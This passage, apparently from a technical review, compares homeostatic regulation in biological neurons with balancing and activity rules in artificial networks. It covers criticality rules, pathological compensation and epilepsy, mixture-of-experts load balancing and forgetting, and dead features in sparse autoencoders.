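The researchers first ran the rule without training on a task, in networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 units that received MNIST images of handwritten digits. They multiplied the starting weights by factors from 0.25, which made signals vanish within a few layers, to 2, which made them grow from layer to layer. After 20 passes through the images with c = 0.001, all the networks had reached the same state and the same average weight size, with very little variation over five runs.

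This state was close to critical by two measures. The branching parameter, which is the activity of the output layer divided by that of the input, converged to 1. The largest Lyapunov exponent approached 0. This exponent measures how fast a tiny change in the input grows per layer in the direction of fastest growth. An exponent of 0.1 would magnify the change about 2.7 times over ten layers.

The first result follows almost directly from the rule, which pushes every unit towards the activity of the input. The second result is more informative, because the rule never measures how small changes spread. The rule is local in that each unit uses only its own activity, but all units share a threshold calculated from the input layer.

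Vock and Meisel then trained networks with 1,000 units per hidden layer to recognize the digits, applying the rule after every step of gradient descent. With gradient descent alone, the Lyapunov exponent rose above zero, so the network amplified small changes to the input more and more as training went on. The rule opposed this, and across the five step sizes they tried, from c = 0.00001 to 0.001, larger values kept the network closer to criticality.

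Accuracy fell as c increased, and the network trained without the rule was the most accurate. The rule alters each weight about once every 200 batches, or nine times per pass through the training images, so at the largest step it could move a weight by up to 0.009 per pass. This is a substantial change, since the starting weights in the first experiment were between −0.05 and 0.05 before scaling.

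The researchers explain the loss of accuracy by comparing the directions of the two updates. The cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones) was low and negative, and it became more negative as c increased. They conclude that the rule and the task gradient move the weights in substantially different directions.

The negative sign supports this, but the size of the similarity is hard to interpret. The rule changes only 0.5 per cent of the weights at a time, so if the gradient were spread evenly over all the weights, the similarity could not go beyond about ±0.07, even if the two agreed or disagreed perfectly on the weights the rule changed. We should also expect some opposition whenever two forces act on the same weights, because training settles where the forces are equal and opposite, as in the earlier penalty calculation.

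The experiment therefore leaves open whether critical dynamics themselves harm classification or whether the harm comes from how the rule reaches them. Unlike exact synaptic scaling, the rule does not preserve the ratios between weights. Ten increases at the largest step turn weights of 0.01 and 0.04 into 0.02 and 0.05, which cuts their ratio from 4 to 2.5. The experiment did not include a multiplicative version of the rule, or one that adjusts a separate gain for each unit.

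### What separate parameters do and do not solve

A regulator that has its own parameter does not overwrite what the network has learned. The conflict between the two targets remains, but it takes another form:

| Regulator | What it changes | Result of a conflict with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed activity penalty | trained weights | a compromise between the two targets |
| Local weight rule | trained weights | a compromise, with altered ratios between weights |
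| Threshold offset | a separate offset | the offset and the learned bias can grow in opposite directions |
| Routing bias | a separate bias per expert | a limited gap between biases, if scores are bounded |

The trained weights also adapt to the separate parameters. An expert learns from the tokens that the routing biases send to it, and later layers learn from the outputs of units with shifted thresholds. Resetting the biases and threshold offsets to zero after training would therefore not produce the same network as training without them.

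Vock and Meisel propose reducing the conflict by letting a signal about task performance influence the homeostatic rule. In earlier work, they added a criticality term to the loss, so that gradient descent optimized for both criticality and task performance, and they report that this improved learning. That method requires a calculation over the whole network, which the local rule was designed to avoid.

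## When the target is met but the function suffers

A regulator can hold its measured quantity exactly at the target while the neuron or network works badly. This can happen because the regulator responds to only one statistic, and many internal states give that statistic the same value. The system performs its function in only some of those states.

A hypothetical neuron has two inputs. One carries a signal that alternates between 0 and 10, and the other stays at 5. If their synapses have strengths a and b, the firing rate is a times the signal plus 5b, and its average is 5a + 5b. The average meets a target of 5 whenever a + b = 1. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, the rate follows the signal, alternating between 1 and 9. If an injury destroys the first synapse, the rate falls to a constant 1. Synaptic scaling then multiplies the remaining synapse's strength by 5, which restores the average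 to 5, but the neuron now fires at 5 whatever the signal does.

### Degeneracy

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different combinations of parts produce the same output. Yang and Prescott contrast it with redundancy. A building with two power lines has a redundant supply, and a building with one line and a generator has a degenerate one. The second arrangement is usually safer, because a hurricane that cuts one line may well cut the other.

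Neurons gain robustness in the same way. Three channel types might give equal excitability in the proportions 20:20:60, 0:20:80 or 50:50:0, so a neuron that loses one type can often compensate with the others. *Complex Parameter Landscape for a Complex Neuron Model* reports several sets of conductances that reproduced the same detailed activity. One potassium channel's conductance varied by a factor of 6.2 across these sets. But when conductances were changed by similar amounts one at a time, the model no longer reproduced the activity, so the conductances have to vary together.

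Suppose a neuron adjusts n channel types to hold m properties at their targets. In general, the channel levels can still vary in n − m independent directions without moving those properties off target. With one property, the combinations that meet the target form a curve if there are two channel types and a surface if there are three. Feedback returns the neuron to this curve or surface after a disturbance, but it does not stop the neuron from drifting along it, because the error is zero everywhere on it.

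Yang and Prescott describe combinations of ion channels that produce equal excitability but require very different amounts of energy per spike. Sodium current raises the voltage during a spike, and potassium current lowers it again. If both flow at once, they partly cancel, and the cell uses extra energy to pump the ions back.

A neuron can regulate its energy use as well as its firing rate. Each additional target removes one degree of freedom, but it also creates a new way to fail, because the channel combinations that give the right firing rate may not include any that give the right energy use. The neuron then either meets the more strongly regulated target at the expense of the other or settles on a compromise that misses both. Having more adjustable channels makes it more likely that some combination meets both targets, so degeneracy also helps solve the problem it contributes to.

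### Compensation that makes a loss worse

Regulation can compensate for losing one type of channel but make the loss of another type worse. Suppose a neuron has S sodium channels, C calcium channels and K potassium channels, and its average activity is S + C − K, with a target of 4. When activity is too low, a single error signal raises S and lowers K by equal amounts. When activity is too high, it does the reverse. Strong spikes need both sodium and potassium current, so let S + K represent spike strength.

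| State | S | C | K | Average activity | Spike strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Calcium channels lost | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| The same, after regulation | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Potassium channels lost | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| The same, after regulation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Regulation restores the average with zero error after the loss of either calcium or potassium channels. It does this without harming the spikes when calcium channels are lost, but when potassium channels are lost, it can lower activity only by removing sodium channels, which weakens the spikes further.

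O'Leary, Williams, Franci and Marder found both outcomes in a far more realistic model in 2014. In each model neuron, one calcium signal controlled the production of all channel types. Regulation compensated for some channel losses, but after others the regulation itself destroyed the neuron's function, which they called pathological compensation.

Neurons that drive rhythmic movements in crustaceans keep similar firing patterns while they grow several-fold. *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary, 2020) showed in a model that one feedback loop can compensate for this growth by sensing average calcium influx and adjusting several conductances together, but that deleting particular ion channels can defeat the compensation.

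An experiment in fruit flies hints that real neurons can respond in this way. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* reports that adding a bacterial sodium channel to the cells that store odour memories made them less excitable and reduced their spiking, although the same channel makes other neurons more excitable. The flies did not learn to avoid an odour. The cells had also reduced their own sodium channels at the site where spikes begin, which suggests that they were regulating sodium influx. If so, they kept sodium influx, which is related to firing, stable at the expense of firing itself. The evidence is indirect, because the added channel could also have suppressed spikes without any regulation.

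However, a neuron need not depend on a single activity signal. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* proposes that fruit fly neurons also respond to the loss of a specific channel. Flies without the potassium channel Shal switch on a set of genes specific to that loss, and activity-dependent regulation then works within this response. Such a neuron could respond differently to a missing potassium channel than to a missing calcium channel, although the paper includes other possible explanations for its results.

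### Homeostasis and seizures

A network that loses much of its input can compensate by strengthening its internal connections. Suppose its average firing rate is r = I + wr, where I is the external input and w is the strength of recurrent excitation, so that r = I/(1 − w). With I = 4 and w = 0.2, the rate is 5. If an injury reduces I to 1, homeostasis can restore the rate to 5 by raising w to 0.8. But external input then accounts for a fifth of the firing instead of four-fifths, and a lasting change in input changes the rate four times as much as before. The network is also closer to w = 1, where activity grows without limit.

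Houweling and colleagues proposed in 2005 that this kind of compensation could explain epilepsy after a head injury. In their model of cortex cut off from its inputs, a rule for maintaining firing rates strengthened excitatory synapses. The network then produced slowly repeating bursts like those recorded in isolated cortex.

Fröhlich, Bazhenov and Sejnowski varied the amount of lost input in a 2008 model. Synaptic scaling restored the average firing rate however much input the network lost. The network's behaviour hardly changed below a critical loss. Above it, slow rhythmic discharges appeared, individual neurons fired in bursts, and the network transmitted much less information about its remaining input, but measuring only the average rate would not have revealed these changes.

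According to *Sleep and Epilepsy Link by Plasticity*, Avramescu and Timofeev recorded from cats two, four and six weeks after cutting the white matter beneath an area of cortex. They found weak activity with long silent periods, as well as stronger synapses. This fits the models, in which compensation follows lost input, but it does not show that the compensation causes seizures.

*Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* reports that blocking activity in the living hippocampus increased the network's later response to stimulation, again as the models require. But the paper also cites an example of harmless compensation, in which certain hippocampal neurons had large, lasting changes in several ion currents after a head injury, yet fired as before in response to injected current.

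Timing is a more serious difficulty. *Homeostatic structural plasticity can account for topology changes following deafferentation* points out that scaling takes hours, whereas seizures can first occur up to five years after an injury. It suggests that scaling may explain early seizures and that slow rewiring, which is also homeostatic, better explains later ones. *Divide and Conquer* notes that only some head injuries lead to epilepsy, often after a delay. A critical level of lost input could explain why some patients don't develop epilepsy, but so could many other differences between injuries.

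Lignani, Baldelli and Marra (2020), in *Homeostatic Plasticity in Epilepsy*, consider whether homeostasis may fail to control activity or its response may itself be harmful. They find relatively little experimental evidence to decide between the two. The distinction matters for treatment. Yang and Prescott compare a brain that maintains an abnormal level of activity to a patient with fever, whose body counteracts attempts to cool it. They suggest that this resistance could be one reason about a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs, though nobody has shown it.

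Even if the models are right, compensation may be better than none. Without it, the damaged network would stay nearly silent, and in the 2008 model the harm appeared only after a large loss of input.

### Equal loads and unsuited experts

Experts can also carry equal load while dividing the work very differently. If the data contains equal amounts of code and prose, two experts can each take one subject or half of both, and load balancing does not favour specialization.

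In OLMoE, the open language model used in some of the balancing experiments, certain experts receive almost all the tokens from particular subjects. Some kinds of knowledge are needed more often than others in text, so specialized experts would not naturally have equal loads. Guo and colleagues argued in 2025 that forcing equal loads therefore sends some tokens to experts that lack the relevant knowledge, and that this is why balancing losses reduce specialization.

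Hou and Yurtsever tested for this with a measure of how much a token's subject reveals about the experts that process it:

I = H(expert) − average over subjects of H(expert, given the subject).

H is entropy, as before. I is zero if every subject uses the experts in the same proportions, and its maximum for the seven subjects tested is ln 7, or 1.95. With 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens from each subject, I was 0.141 for OLMoE. Shuffling the subject labels reduced it to 0.0007, so the experts do specialize by subject, but only slightly.

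They then trained OLMoE further on computer code alone, starting each balancing method from scratch, and repeated the measurement. For the two methods with routing biases, they also measured the router with its biases set to zero.

| Method | MaxVio on code | I | I without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 5.79 | 0.137 | – |
| Balancing loss | 4.29 | 0.110 | – |
| Sign rule | 0.46 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
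| Linear integrator | 0.11 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

The biases removed nearly half of the specialization present without balancing. Setting them to zero reversed more than half of that reduction, and the rest was in the trained weights. The balancing loss has no biases to remove, so its whole effect is in the weights. Increasing its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.4 still left the loads less even than with the biases, and the router retained less information about the subject.

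The damage depended on the data. After training on OLMoE's older mixture of text, the linear integrator had a MaxVio of 0.07, compared with 0.91 without balancing. Balancing barely changed the score (0.145, compared with 0.146 without it) because different subjects could go to different experts. On code alone, equal load requires the router to spread one subject over all the experts.

A lower score does not by itself show that the model performs worse, because experts could specialize in something other than subject, such as grammar. Performance has to be measured separately.

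### What the model forgets

Hou and Yurtsever also tested the model's predictions in the same training runs, each of which lasted 16,500 steps, or about 540 million tokens of code. They measured the model's perplexity on new code and on text like what it had seen earlier, along with its accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Method | MaxVio on code | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, older text | MMLU |
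|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 0.55 |
| No balancing | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| Balancing loss | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| Sign rule | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 |
| Linear integrator | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 |

The linear integrator looks best on load and code performance, but it harms performance on older text and MMLU. Most of the forgetting came from training on code, which raised perplexity on older text from 5.46 to 7.23 even without balancing. The linear integrator added another 0.16. This extra increase grew to 0.65 when training lasted twice as long, and was 0.66 at five times the original length.

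The researchers also tried a gentler start, in which the balancer adapted to the older text before the switch to code. The model trained with the linear integrator again forgot more than the one trained without balancing, with a perplexity of 6.28 against 6.07 and an MMLU score of 0.48 against 0.51. Each result comes from one run, but the two bias methods agree closely, and the difference appears with both starts and at all three training lengths.

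When Hou and Yurtsever set the linear integrator's biases to zero after training on code, perplexity on older text fell from 7.39 to 7.20, slightly below the 7.23 of the model without balancing. This suggests that, at least for the shortest training, the main cause of the harm was that biases adjusted to even out the load on code were sending older text to the wrong experts. Hou and Yurtsever suspect instead that the biases send code to experts that hold older knowledge, and that training on the code overwrites it. But zeroing the biases would not restore overwritten knowledge, so the experts had probably kept most of it.

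With the gentler start, removing the biases lowered perplexity from 6.28 to 6.14. About a third of the gap remained, so overwriting may explain some of the gap. The researchers report this test only for the shortest training and did not repeat MMLU without the biases. Removing the biases also brought back most of the imbalance, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it.

The case for the biases is strongest against methods that achieve similar balance. The balancing loss with a coefficient of 0.4 kept the loads about as even as the linear integrator did, but gave worse perplexity on both older text (7.60) and code (2.25). Leaving the loads unbalanced preserves more knowledge, but the busiest expert in a layer then processes about 85 per cent of the tokens instead of 24 per cent. A developer training on a single subject has to weigh that loss of speed against the extra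 forgetting from balancing. Mixing some older text into the new data might reduce the conflict, though Hou and Yurtsever did not test this.

### Are revived units useful?

Reviving a dead unit can only add to what a network could represent, since a dead unit contributes nothing. But a unit can fire at a sensible rate and still detect nothing useful or duplicate another unit.

Sparse autoencoders offer a good test because researchers can train them on artificial data whose true features they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such data from 16,384 features and trained autoencoders with 4,096 learned features. They scored each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it most resembled. The score, F1, combines the share of the detector's activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's occurrences it catches, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

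One design, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. It never had a dead feature in the tests, and it reconstructed the data better than the other designs, but it was poor at recovering the true features. When the researchers put the same number of true features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its features matched the true ones less well. It was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error.

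The most accurate detectors came from Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first 128 features must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first 512, and so on. These detectors reached an F1 of about 0.88, even though the design was especially prone to dead features when few features could be active at once. Ranking the two designs by their number of live features would therefore have put them in the wrong order in those settings.

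Simon and colleagues found a similar mismatch in autoencoders trained on the protein model ESM3. Rescaling every input to a standard size cut the share of dead features from about 75 to about 20 per cent, but the autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts. Mean-centering, which removes the constant offset that causes dead features, improved both measures. With 8,192 features, it raised the number of concepts captured from 73 to 127 out of 187. On artificial data, the average similarity between the true features and their closest learned ones was 0.97 with mean-centering and 0.38 without it.

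Some evidence also favours revival by an auxiliary loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested group of features in the Matryoshka autoencoder its own reconstruction error to reduce. This left fewer dead features and improved the autoencoder's scores, most clearly when few features could be active at once. So revived features can probably become useful if the training signal gives them something specific to learn. But these comparisons use scores for whole autoencoders, and an auxiliary loss could also change features that were never dead. To settle this, researchers would have to record which features had been dead and score those separately.

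### Measurements that expose a bad solution

A useful check measures something that the regulator does not control, preferably by testing the system's function:

| Regulated quantity | Further measurement | Sign of a bad solution |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's average rate | firing in response to a range of inputs | similar responses to different inputs |
| A network's average rate | response to a brief extra input | a larger or longer response than before |
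| Expert load | perplexity on each subject, with and without routing biases | lower perplexity without the biases |
| Share of live units | each revived unit's accuracy as a detector, and the effect of removing it | no loss when the unit is removed |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark also includes a uniqueness score. This is the number of different true features that the learned features match best, divided by the number of learned features. If 100 revived features all detect the same true feature, each may have an excellent F1, but their uniqueness is 0.01.

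Measuring a system's parts is less informative than measuring what they do. The hippocampal neurons with altered currents fired normally, but they would have looked damaged to anyone who recorded only the currents.

The right comparison is between the regulated system and the same system after the same disturbance but without the regulator. For seizures, that would mean blocking the homeostatic response after an injury and seeing whether epilepsy still develops. In the code experiment, the model without balancing provides this comparison.
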